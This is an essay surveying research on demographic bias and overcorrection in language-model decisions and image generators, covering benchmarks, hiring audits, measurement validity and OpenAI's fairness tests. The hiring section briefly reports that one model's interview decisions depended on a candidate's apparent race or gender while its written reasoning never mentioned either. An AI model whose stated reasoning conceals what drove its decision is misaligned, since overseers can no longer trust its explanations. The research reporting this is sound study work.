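Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores.

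They then gave three of the larger models four anti-bias instructions from earlier research. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on normative questions, but some factual answers changed too. With the instructions, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither women nor men were. The asylum benchmark was an exception, perhaps because the instructions made models more willing to choose one of the groups than to deny asylum to both.

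The instructions are partly to blame. One says that it is "NOT legal" to consider any protected characteristic and that the model is supposed to answer as if it had never seen them. A model that follows this instruction can't answer the question about the war bonnet as the benchmark requires. But another instruction requires only an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes, and a correct statement about labour statistics already meets that requirement.

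Wang and colleagues tried instructions with the opposite aim, telling models that fair treatment need not be identical treatment. The models then recognised more differences on the normative benchmarks, but they also drew more distinctions where they shouldn't have. A diversity sentence attached to every image prompt has the same weakness, because it pushes the model in one direction without helping it recognise which kind of case it is dealing with.

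Newer models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative benchmarks on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They compared each model's first answer with its answers after three follow-up prompts. Two of the prompts asked the model to avoid bias, and the third only repeated the question. They also tried a two-step method, in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. Each cell in the table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's share of correct answers where the groups should be treated differently, then where they should be treated alike. The second figure is derived from the published accuracy scores.

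| Benchmark | First answer | After a follow-up (average) | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% / 97% | 1% / 98% | 42% / 96% |
| Offensive statements | 27% / 92% | 12% / 95% | 44% / 94% |
| Extra recruitment | 77% / 44% | 25% / 91% | 90% / 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% / 96% | 12% / 100% | 56% / 65% |

After the follow-ups, the model treated groups alike almost everywhere. The two-step method helped on the first two benchmarks, but on recruitment it mostly replaced one error with another. The model now singled out a group in 86% of the cases where the benchmark's correct answer was equal treatment.

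Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have difference awareness but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Their checks only partly support this. When they replaced GPT-5.6 Luna's first-step verdict with the wrong one, the model still recognised 42.7% of the differences between offensive statements, compared with 43.9% when they supplied the right one. The gain on that benchmark therefore probably doesn't come from working out which differences matter.

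The pattern has exceptions. For GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, the follow-ups raised the DiffAware score on offensive statements from 13% to 49%. All the models had to answer with a single letter, so they might do better if they could reason first.

Benchmark scores can vary widely with the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tried 22 prompt variants on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, and the model's DiffAware score on offensive statements ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. Some of the answers that the benchmarks count as correct are also doubtful. In an example that Zhang and colleagues paraphrase, an atheist should avoid wearing a nazar, an amulet against the evil eye, while a Turkish person need not. This answer is doubtful because some Turkish people are atheists and shops all over Turkey sell nazars to tourists.

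### Did training make models ignore differences?

Wang and colleagues suspect that alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and respect its developer's norms, favours equal treatment. But in the five models they tested both before and after this training, DiffAware and CtxtAware were both higher afterwards. Part of the improvement may be because base models, which haven't been aligned, are often bad at multiple-choice questions. Fairness training could still have lowered the scores while other parts of alignment raised them by more, but it remains only a suspected cause of low difference awareness.

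*Aligned but Blind* (2025) gives more direct evidence for a narrower effect. It compares a base model with its aligned version on word associations, where an unbiased model would link "black" and "white" to negative items equally often. The base model chose "black" for these items 64% of the time and the aligned model 91%, even though alignment had reduced its agreement with openly racist statements. The aligned model seems to have read the ambiguous words as colours, so it didn't apply what it had learned about race. When the prompts used racially distinctive names instead, the rate of biased answers fell to 38.5%. Alignment as a whole caused the increase, but the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

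### Decisions about people: Claude 2

Banks assessing loans and employers reading résumés should usually ignore race and gender. A language model can fail at these tasks by letting either one affect its decision, and researchers have been surprised by which groups the model favors.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test at Anthropic. The researchers had a language model write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a visa, make a job offer or approve a mortgage. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. They repeated each scenario for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. In a second version, a name suggested the person's race and gender.

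The discrimination score compares each group with a 60-year-old white man:

score = logit P(yes | group) − logit P(yes | baseline), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

A regression estimated these differences across all the scenarios. A score of zero means no discrimination, and a positive score means the model favours the group. A score of +1 raises a baseline 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%, but raises a baseline of 90% only to 96%.

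Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, but was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when only a name indicated race, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Simple instructions effectively reduced these differences. Telling the model that it couldn't legally consider protected characteristics lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15, while its decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

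Tamkin and colleagues offer two possible causes. The people who rated the model's answers during training may have had different preferences from the average American voter. Or training examples meant to counter racism and sexism may have taught the model a general preference for the groups they were meant to protect, much as fine-tuning an image model on job titles can change pictures of other people. They tested neither explanation, so fairness training is only a suspected cause.

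Equal treatment isn't obviously right in all 70 scenarios, either. Two are about whether to go on a date, and Wang and colleagues object to a standard that requires people to be equally willing to date someone of any age or gender.

### Hiring with a company's careers page

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions were less reliable than this early success suggested. They gave models real résumés, changed only the details that signalled race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. In this simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

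Large gaps in interview rates appeared when researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, though some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. Every gap favoured Black or female candidates.

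Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. The racial gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

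Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal representations while the models ran. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *v*. They averaged these lists for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that tracks race. The edit sets every candidate's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, *b*:

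v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the candidate's original position. If one group averages 2 along this direction and the other averages 6, every candidate ends up at 4. The software makes the same edit for gender, at every layer of the model.

With the same anti-bias instructions in the prompt, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models.

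This seems a good solution for screening résumés, where race and gender shouldn't matter. It would be risky as a permanent change to a general assistant, which also has to answer questions such as why a store can ban baseball caps but not hijabs. Karvonen and Marks didn't test the edited models on questions like that.

Meta's page contained phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which could have prompted the models to favour minorities. When the researchers deleted all such wording, the gaps stayed about the same size, which ruled it out as the cause. Something in the models' training is a more likely cause, but the experiment didn't test training.

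### Audits from 2026

Later audits mostly find gaps in the same direction, but they do not always find one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

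The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender, so a reversed bias isn't inevitable in current models.

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first reversed the bias and then, as the techniques improved, removed it. This is plausible for OpenAI's models, but the evidence for the first stage comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one 2023 model in the study. Claude 2, released the same year, didn't share GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for white men.

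*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities, in six models across three decision tasks, including hiring.

Overcorrection alone doesn't explain other results. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, yet they recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to him. A general preference for women would not produce both results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, also notes a finding that goes against the usual preference for women, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job descriptions.

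Because these audits examine finished models, they can't show that fairness training caused the gaps. *Biases in the Blind Spot* points out that a cleaner test would compare a base model with the same model after further training.

### Comparing models before and after alignment

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of base and aligned models. Each model chose between two candidates in 70,800 match-ups across 177 US occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The first two columns of figures below are derived from the published changes between base and aligned models, and the last comes from a review of experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers.

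| Effect on a candidate's chances | Base models | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black rather than white | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled rather than not | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Alignment therefore causes larger gaps, at least in these open models, but it also teaches them to do the task at all. Qualifications had almost no effect on the base models' choices, which were nearly random. After alignment, the weight on each qualification was roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, while the weights on being a woman and on being Black were about five times as large. Gender and race therefore became only about 10% to 50% more important relative to qualifications, far less than the headline increases of 396% and 413%. The penalty for disability also grew, but by less than the weights on qualifications.

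The penalty for disabled candidates also counts against the idea that alignment teaches models to favour every disadvantaged group. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose data is fully public. Its safety data contains 34% fewer examples supporting equality for disabled people than examples supporting gender equality, and 40% fewer than examples supporting racial equality. This fits the theory that such examples produce the advantages for women and Black candidates. A direct test would require retraining Olmo 3 without those examples to see whether the advantages shrink.

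## Stating what fair depiction means in a given context

In most of the hiring tests, it was clear in advance that two candidates with the same résumé should get the same decision. An aim such as "depict people fairly" is much less specific. It doesn't settle how many doctors should be women, or who should appear in a picture of 1943. When a company goes straight from such an aim to detailed instructions, the instructions can contradict themselves, as OpenAI's December 2023 rule for DALL·E 3 did.

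Social scientists have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, because terms such as "democracy" and "media bias" are just as vague. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative models as a social science measurement problem and adapt social scientists' methods to it.

### From a vague aim to a number

The framework has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term such as "fair depiction".
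2. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which specifies what to observe and how the observations combine.
3. The *instruments* are the tools and procedures that collect the observations, such as classifiers, instructions for human raters and scoring rules.
4. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

The running example in the paper is text that demeans social groups. A developer first chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and disabled people. A general definition, such as text that threatens people's dignity, is too vague, so the developer lists specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. The developer trains a classifier or recruits raters only after defining this score. The raters could be linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers.

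Writing the definition down first lets more people take part. Few users can inspect a classifier, but a disabled person can read the list of patterns and object that it doesn't include calling disabled people "inspirational". A written definition also helps separate disagreements about what counts as fair from errors in measuring it. DivBench treats "suffragette" as a word that specifies a person's race, and a better classifier wouldn't resolve an objection to that choice, whereas FairFace assigning a face to the wrong group is a measurement error.

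An instrument is valid if its numbers reflect the concept well enough for its purpose. Suppose a developer measures overcorrection with a classifier that checks whether the people in each picture contradict a gender or race that the prompt states or implies, and the classifier finds a mismatch in 8% of pictures. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, and each could reveal a different problem with this figure.

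| Kind of validity | What it asks | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and method look reasonable? | A colleague notices that no prompt involves fiction |
| Content | Does the score cover the important parts of the concept, and nothing else? | It ignores age and disability |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? | Trained human raters find only 3% |
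| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | It is just as high with the fairness intervention switched off |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Adding "diverse" to every prompt doesn't raise it |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events? | It is no higher for the prompts that draw complaints |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | The team lowers it by refusing historical prompts |

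The discriminant check matters especially for overcorrection, because some mismatches, like those in Meta's pictures of mixed-race couples, probably have nothing to do with a diversity rule. Evidence that a score is valid for one use doesn't automatically apply to another, so a score that works for job titles needs new checks before anyone uses it for history.

### Harms that pull against each other

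A definition of fair depiction also has to name the harm it should prevent. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a community-driven evaluation of image generators, warns that a vague label such as "algorithmic bias" can obscure who bears the consequences.

In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) identify four harms in image tagging, the software that attaches descriptive words to photographs:

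- *Reifying* a group means treating it as natural and fixed, as software does when it assigns everyone one of two genders from their appearance.
- *Stereotyping* means applying an overgeneralised belief, such as tagging female doctors "nurse".
- *Demeaning* means suggesting that a group deserves less respect, for instance by tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume".
- *Erasing* means failing to recognise a group or the relevance of belonging to it. Tagging a march of women suffragists "people", "walking" and "street" does this.

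Fixing one representational harm can worsen another. If a company removes all tags for social groups, its software stops reifying those groups but may erase them. If it makes the software give photographs of Black and white football players the same mix of tags, it may reduce stereotyping, but Katzman and colleagues note that critics can see this as denying that race affects people's lives.

Similar conflicts arise in image generation. Someone might add women and Black people to a picture of the US Senate in 1850 because historical pictures so rarely show them. But the new picture misrepresents who held power. Like the tags on the suffragists' march, it also omits what explains the scene, in this case the laws and customs that kept everyone else out. Overcorrection can therefore cause the same type of harm the intervention was supposed to reduce.

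Adding people by race also requires a list of races, and developers and researchers have drawn up quite different ones. Using a label from such a list pushes the image model to make race visible, and an auditor's classifier then infers race from the generated face. Both steps reify race by reinforcing the idea that it is something a face displays. But a developer who uses no labels can't count who is missing, so checking for erasure probably requires some reification.

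Katzman and colleagues think the intended use can at least partly settle such conflicts. The developer of a social media site might remove risky tags to avoid demeaning anyone, while the developer of software that describes photographs to blind people might keep them, because leaving out who is in the picture would be worse. Katzman and colleagues also show that each common way of measuring fairness can be used for all four harms. Someone who reads that "the gender distribution is now equal" therefore can't tell which harm the developer was trying to reduce.

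### Acts, effects and changed minds

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this list in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished the words someone says, the act they perform by saying them, and the effect on the world. With "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request and the effect is that the salt arrives. Corvi and colleagues classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and the harm as an effect of those acts, which is that an unjust social hierarchy becomes more entrenched.

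Corvi and colleagues treat reifying a group as a consequence of the other three kinds of act, not as a fourth kind. They also reverse a causal claim by Katzman and colleagues, who hold that software can cause all four harms by assigning people to groups without their consent. Corvi and colleagues reply that the loss of self-identification results from describing people as members of groups. This second dispute has little bearing on most generated pictures, since an invented person, such as a doctor, has no identity to override.

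Their definition of erasure is more useful here. An erasing act makes the groups in a hierarchy look more alike than they are, and one form they list is minimising a group's suffering, including by denying historical events. Gemini's racially varied soldiers in Nazi-style uniforms arguably fit this definition, because the Nazi state persecuted Black Germans and the pictures show Black people among its enforcers. Google surely didn't intend this, but the pictures could still mislead a viewer who doesn't know the history.

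Corvi and colleagues cover only language, and they look for particular kinds of output rather than patterns across many outputs. They expect the framework to extend to other media and to such patterns with some adaptation. Pictures would need considerable adaptation, because demographic bias often appears only across many of them. The meaning of even a single picture can depend on its prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that neither a portrait of a Black woman nor the words "an angry person" are offensive alone, but that the portrait may reproduce a stereotype if a generator returns it for those words.

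In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) object that most definitions of representational harm rely on visible behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination, and propose to include changes in people's beliefs, emotions and stress. In their main example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets only men. A girl who reads the list may become less likely to consider the sport, even though nobody loses a job or a loan.

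Psychologists already have questionnaires for many such changes, including scales for distress, regret about decisions and perceived competence. Using them is harder, because a developer would need answers from before and after people used the product, and Chien and Danks concede that tracing some harms could take years or decades. That is too slow for a release test, but a company could run a smaller study before choosing a default. Such a study can find effects like the one in the experiment where attractive generated faces lowered people's ratings of real job applicants.

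They also doubt that developers can cancel out a stereotype by changing who is depicted. Replacing a male robber in a story with a female one doesn't stop readers from associating crime with men, and it doesn't make the female robber realistic. The order of pictures matters too, because if a search returns 100 pictures of male computer scientists and then 100 of female ones, most people will see only men. An even split across thousands of pictures is therefore a poor target if the first four are all alike.

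More pictures of a group aren't always an improvement. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a literature review, counts both over-exposure and under-exposure as representational harms.

### Five prompts worked through

The table below is a constructed example of a specification, not any developer's policy, and its targets are open to the objections discussed after the table. The table turns the background concept, fair depiction, into a systematised concept for five prompts, and the instruments and measurements follow.

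| Prompt | Stated, implied and open attributes | What settles them | Target | Ask the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Implied: adult. Open: gender, race | Nothing for one picture; labour statistics for many | The profession's make-up in the user's country, as a published default | No, but show a varied set |
| "a Black teacher in a classroom" | Stated: the teacher's race. Open: the teacher's gender, the pupils' gender and race | The user's words; school statistics for the rest | A Black teacher in every picture | No |
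| "a German soldier in 1943" | Stated: nationality. Implied: male, white | Military records and historians' work | A white man, unless the user asks for an exception | No |
| "a wedding in Lagos" | Implied: mostly Black guests, a bride and a groom. Open: religion, ethnic group, wealth, dress | Nigerian law, wedding photographs, people who know the city | Plausible guests in each picture, varied ceremonies across the set | Only if the user needs a particular ceremony |
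| "a female pope in a fantasy novel" | Stated: female. Open: race, age | The user's words, then the novel | A woman in every picture, with race varied until the user decides | Yes, if she is an existing character |

The prompt for a Black teacher doesn't describe the pupils. If the software makes them all Black too, users will get the teacher they asked for, but the image will also suggest that Black teachers teach only Black children.

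The Lagos prompt needs the most local knowledge. A wedding implies at least two people, as Hutchinson and colleagues note, but its appearance varies widely around the world, and they warn that a generator may fall back on Western clothing. Naming Lagos should prevent that, but the generator could then give every guest the same headtie, much as the rewriters in the audit by Urman and colleagues kept adding snow to scenes in Finland. Nigeria's 2006 census didn't ask about religion or ethnicity, so statistics can't supply a full set of proportions. The developer would have to work with people who attend and photograph weddings there.

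Calling the bride and groom "implied" is also debatable. Nigerian law bans same-sex marriage, so a legal wedding in Lagos joins a man and a woman, just as a real pope is a man. But gay couples live in Lagos, and a generator that never shows them repeats the law's exclusion. The table uses the legal definition because the user asked for a wedding in a real city. If a user asks for two grooms in Lagos, the software should draw them.

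The method of measurement has to fit the type of target. For the teacher and the soldier, raters can judge each picture separately, and five white teachers in 100 pictures are five errors. For the doctor, the pictures have to be judged as a set. If the target is 6% Black doctors, to match the US profession, five in 100 pictures would be well within chance variation. The wedding needs both methods. People from Lagos could judge whether each scene is plausible, and someone else could count the kinds of ceremony in the set. For the pope, raters would check gender in each picture and race across the set.

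Whether to ask the user is partly a question of time. Let *r* be the chance that the software's guess is wrong for this user, *c* the time that a wrong guess costs, and *k* the time that a question costs. If the answer always settles the matter, asking saves time on average when

r × c > k

If a wrong picture wastes 60 seconds of the user's time and a question takes 10, asking saves time on average when a guess would be wrong more than one time in six. The software will rarely be that uncertain about the German soldier. But an author who wants to illustrate an existing character probably has a definite face in mind, so a guess will usually be wrong. This calculation includes only the user's time, not any harm to people who see the picture later.

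### Actual or ideal proportions

The target for "a doctor" is based on the assumption that pictures should match the profession as it is, which is one of the four numerical targets described earlier. Chien and Danks argue for going further, by measuring harm against a moral baseline of what people are justly entitled to rather than against the status quo. Suppose a model shows only white or Asian men when a user asks what a computer scientist looks like. More varied pictures could make men less likely to imagine themselves in the job, which counts as a loss to them. But Chien and Danks argue that men had no legitimate claim to that advantage, because it came from biased historical practices.

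This is a good reason to remove the advantage, but it doesn't determine what should replace it. Women already work as computer scientists, so even matching the present workforce would make the pictures more varied and more accurate. Justifying an equal split also requires claiming that pictures should show a just society before it exists.

Supporters of ideal proportions hope that pictures showing them will widen the range of careers children consider. Opponents can reply that people also use pictures to learn what the world is like. If half of all generated programmers were women, viewers might conclude that the gender gap had closed, and campaigns to close it could lose support. Both effects are plausible, and before-and-after surveys like those Chien and Danks propose could compare them.

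Without such evidence, actual proportions seem the better default for a general-purpose tool, because users can easily ask for something else. A publisher of children's books about careers, though, has good reason to choose equal shares. Either way, the choice should be visible to the people who use the pictures.

### Recasting and disputed history

Deliberate recasting is straightforward when the user asks for it. Theatre directors and novelists have long changed the race and gender of historical figures, and a generator that refused to draw a Black Viking queen on request would override an attribute the user stated. However, a picture can circulate without its prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that viewers may be especially prone to believe photorealistic fakes, and a convincing photograph of Black officers in the German army of 1943 could mislead people about who committed that army's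 crimes. A visible label or an obviously painted style would reduce this risk while still giving users the picture they asked for.

Developers face a harder decision with "a queen in a medieval fantasy" when the user mentions no race. Some readers will say that castles and knights imply northern Europe, and others that a world with dragons needn't share Europe's demographics. No record can settle this, so developers should treat race as open and let the user choose from a varied set.

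Evidence of how a real person looked can be incomplete. Cleopatra's dynasty was of Macedonian Greek origin, but historians aren't certain who her mother was. A developer could have the model always draw the best-supported reconstruction, which gives users a clear answer but hides the uncertainty. The model could instead show several possibilities, which reveals the uncertainty but can make a marginal theory look as likely as the mainstream view. Showing better-supported versions more often, with a sentence explaining the doubt, avoids most of both problems.

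This approach should apply only where specialists disagree on the basis of evidence. If public controversy were enough, some of the images would have to reflect Holocaust denial.

### What OpenAI's rules say about unstated intent

Companies could put such decisions into their published rules of behaviour. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on following both the explicit wording of instructions and the intent behind them. Under this section, models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

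The document also ranks instructions by authority, with root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines. Guidelines are defaults that context can override even if the user doesn't mention them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

This ranking would be a sensible basis for a diversity rule. If OpenAI made variety a guideline, the words "in 1943" could override it, just as the pirate request overrides the ban on swearing. At the system level, the same rule would outrank the user's request. The December 2023 rule was in ChatGPT's system prompt, though OpenAI had not yet published a ranking. The *Model Spec* describes an assistant in a conversation, so it is less clear how far the ranking would govern a separate rewriting step. Respecting the user's underlying intent also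 doesn't determine how many of the doctors should be women when the user has no preference.

OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter for pictures when someone asks for a portrait of the woman who was pope in the 850s. Pope Joan is a medieval legend, so a good response might include the portrait and a note that historians don't think she existed. The fantasy prompt contains no such premise, so it needs no correction.

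A well-written diversity rule could still fail in practice if the model does not comply with it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, and as a target rather than a claim that its models already behave this way. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe announced a set of compliance tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the rules provide at least part of a systematised concept, and the tests are an instrument. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers.

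### Who should set the target

Users have the best claim to decide the details they have thought about, because they know whether a picture is for a history lesson or a novel. Maximising their autonomy is also one of OpenAI's stated principles. But other people will see the picture too. And a user who writes "a doctor" usually hasn't considered race, so leaving that choice entirely to the user leaves it to the model's default.

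Members of the depicted group are more likely to notice a caricature, and they bear much of the harm if nobody does. Chien and Danks consider their involvement essential for identifying harms. Wallach and colleagues add that people may feel excluded if a developer consults them only after writing the definition. But members of a group can disagree with each other. Two families in Lagos may disagree about whether a church wedding or a traditional ceremony represents the city, so somebody has to choose whom to consult. Chien and Danks acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement. Giving the depicted group a veto would also let its most powerful members block satire or criticism.

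The developer has to choose some default and, unlike users or community groups, can compare millions of requests. But a company has commercial reasons to avoid controversy and can easily hide its choice, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. Governments can also claim a role in the decision, as the US does in its executive order for models that federal agencies buy.

It makes sense to divide the decision by type of attribute. The user should control stated attributes, and implied ones should follow historical or other evidence. For open attributes, the developer should ask the people depicted which portrayals they find false or insulting, then set a default and publish it. Their objections should carry the most weight on caricature, where they know things the developer doesn't, and less on whether the target should be 6% or 14%, which affects everyone who uses the pictures.

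OpenAI has tried a limited form of public consultation. According to its release notes, the September 2025 update to the *Model Spec* included improvements based on public input from a "Collective Alignment process". Outsiders can influence the document this way, but OpenAI still chooses which suggestions to adopt.

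## Testing for overcorrection before release

A developer that has written down who should appear for which prompts can test a product against that target before release. OpenAI published the results of such a test on 25 March 2025, when it replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives separate results for two errors: too little variety when the prompt leaves a trait open, and variety when history or context rules it out.

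### Individuals and groups

OpenAI measured variety with prompts for one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and labelled the people by gender, race and skin tone. The table gives the share of people in the pictures who received each label.

| Label | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
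|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
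| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

From DALL·E 3 to 4o, White people's share fell by 23 percentage points in images of individuals and 17 in images of groups. Black people's share rose the most of any racial group's, from almost nothing to about a fifth. East Asians became rarer, and neither model drew a measurable share of Southeast Asians or of people with very dark skin. OpenAI concludes that 4o shows less bias than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. That is true of its two summary measures, but they don't show which groups' shares rose or fell.

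(DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, although OpenAI says it scaled all the figures to 100%. It did this because ChatGPT sometimes answered without calling DALL·E 3 at all, so the shares can't show how often a user got no picture.)

One summary measure is the share of prompts whose 20 runs produced more than one value of an attribute. OpenAI calls this the frequency of heterogeneous outputs. The other is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a prompt's outputs are divided among those values.

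| Measure | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

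One exception in 20 pictures is enough to satisfy the first measure, and pictures of groups satisfy it even more easily. If each person had a 10% chance of being a woman, 20 portraits of one person each would include at least one woman 88% of the time, and 20 pictures of three people each would do so 99.8% of the time.

Even so, 4o drew only one gender in all 20 pictures for 54% of the prompts about individuals. If every picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, matching the overall share, that would have happened for about 1% of prompts. The women must be concentrated in certain prompts, presumably for jobs such as nursing, while many other prompts produced only men. A developer who looked only at the overall split of 79% men to 21% women would miss this.

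### Why entropy would reward a mixed set of popes

For a set of pictures in which group *i* has the share *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A set with only one group has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two groups has an entropy of 1 bit. For a split of 80% men and 20% women, the calculation is

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

With seven racial groups, an even split would give 2.81 bits. OpenAI's scale stops at 1, so it presumably divided by the maximum.

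The entropy formula doesn't take the prompt into account. Suppose a model draws 20 medieval popes and four of them are women. The set scores 0.72, while a correct set of 20 men scores 0. If the developer treats higher entropy as better, the inaccurate set ranks above the accurate one. Treating lower entropy as better on such prompts doesn't solve the problem, because a set of 20 female popes also scores 0.

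Using entropy to measure progress also favours equal proportions, because entropy is highest when every group has an equal share. OpenAI writes that its data doesn't imply a single correct balance, and that it expects neither extreme. Yet it plans to judge future progress on gender by increases in entropy and in the frequency of mixed sets. A team that keeps raising entropy is moving towards equal probability, even if no one has chosen that target.

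A measure of distance from a written target avoids both problems. If *qᵢ* is the share that group *i* should have, one simple version is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For popes, the target is 100% men, so a set of 20 pictures with four women is 0.2 from the target, and a set with 20 women is 1.0 from it. For chief executives, with an even target, the same 80/20 split is 0.3 away. Chance adds some distance in small sets. With 20 pictures per prompt, a model that draws men and women equally often will average about 0.09 from an even target.

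### The "ahistorical and unrealistic" test

OpenAI excluded prompts that imply an attribute, such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person", from the variety test and scored them separately. It wanted no variation for these prompts, so it measured how often the people's attributes matched the expected ones. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o scored 97%.

This is direct evidence about overcorrection from a developer, and it is encouraging. Images from 4o became both more varied on open prompts and more accurate on fixed ones, so a better trade-off between the two errors was evidently possible. But we can't tell from the comparison what caused the improvement. The two products differ in the image model, in how the language model controls it and probably in their instructions, and OpenAI did not publish results for either with its fairness measures switched off.

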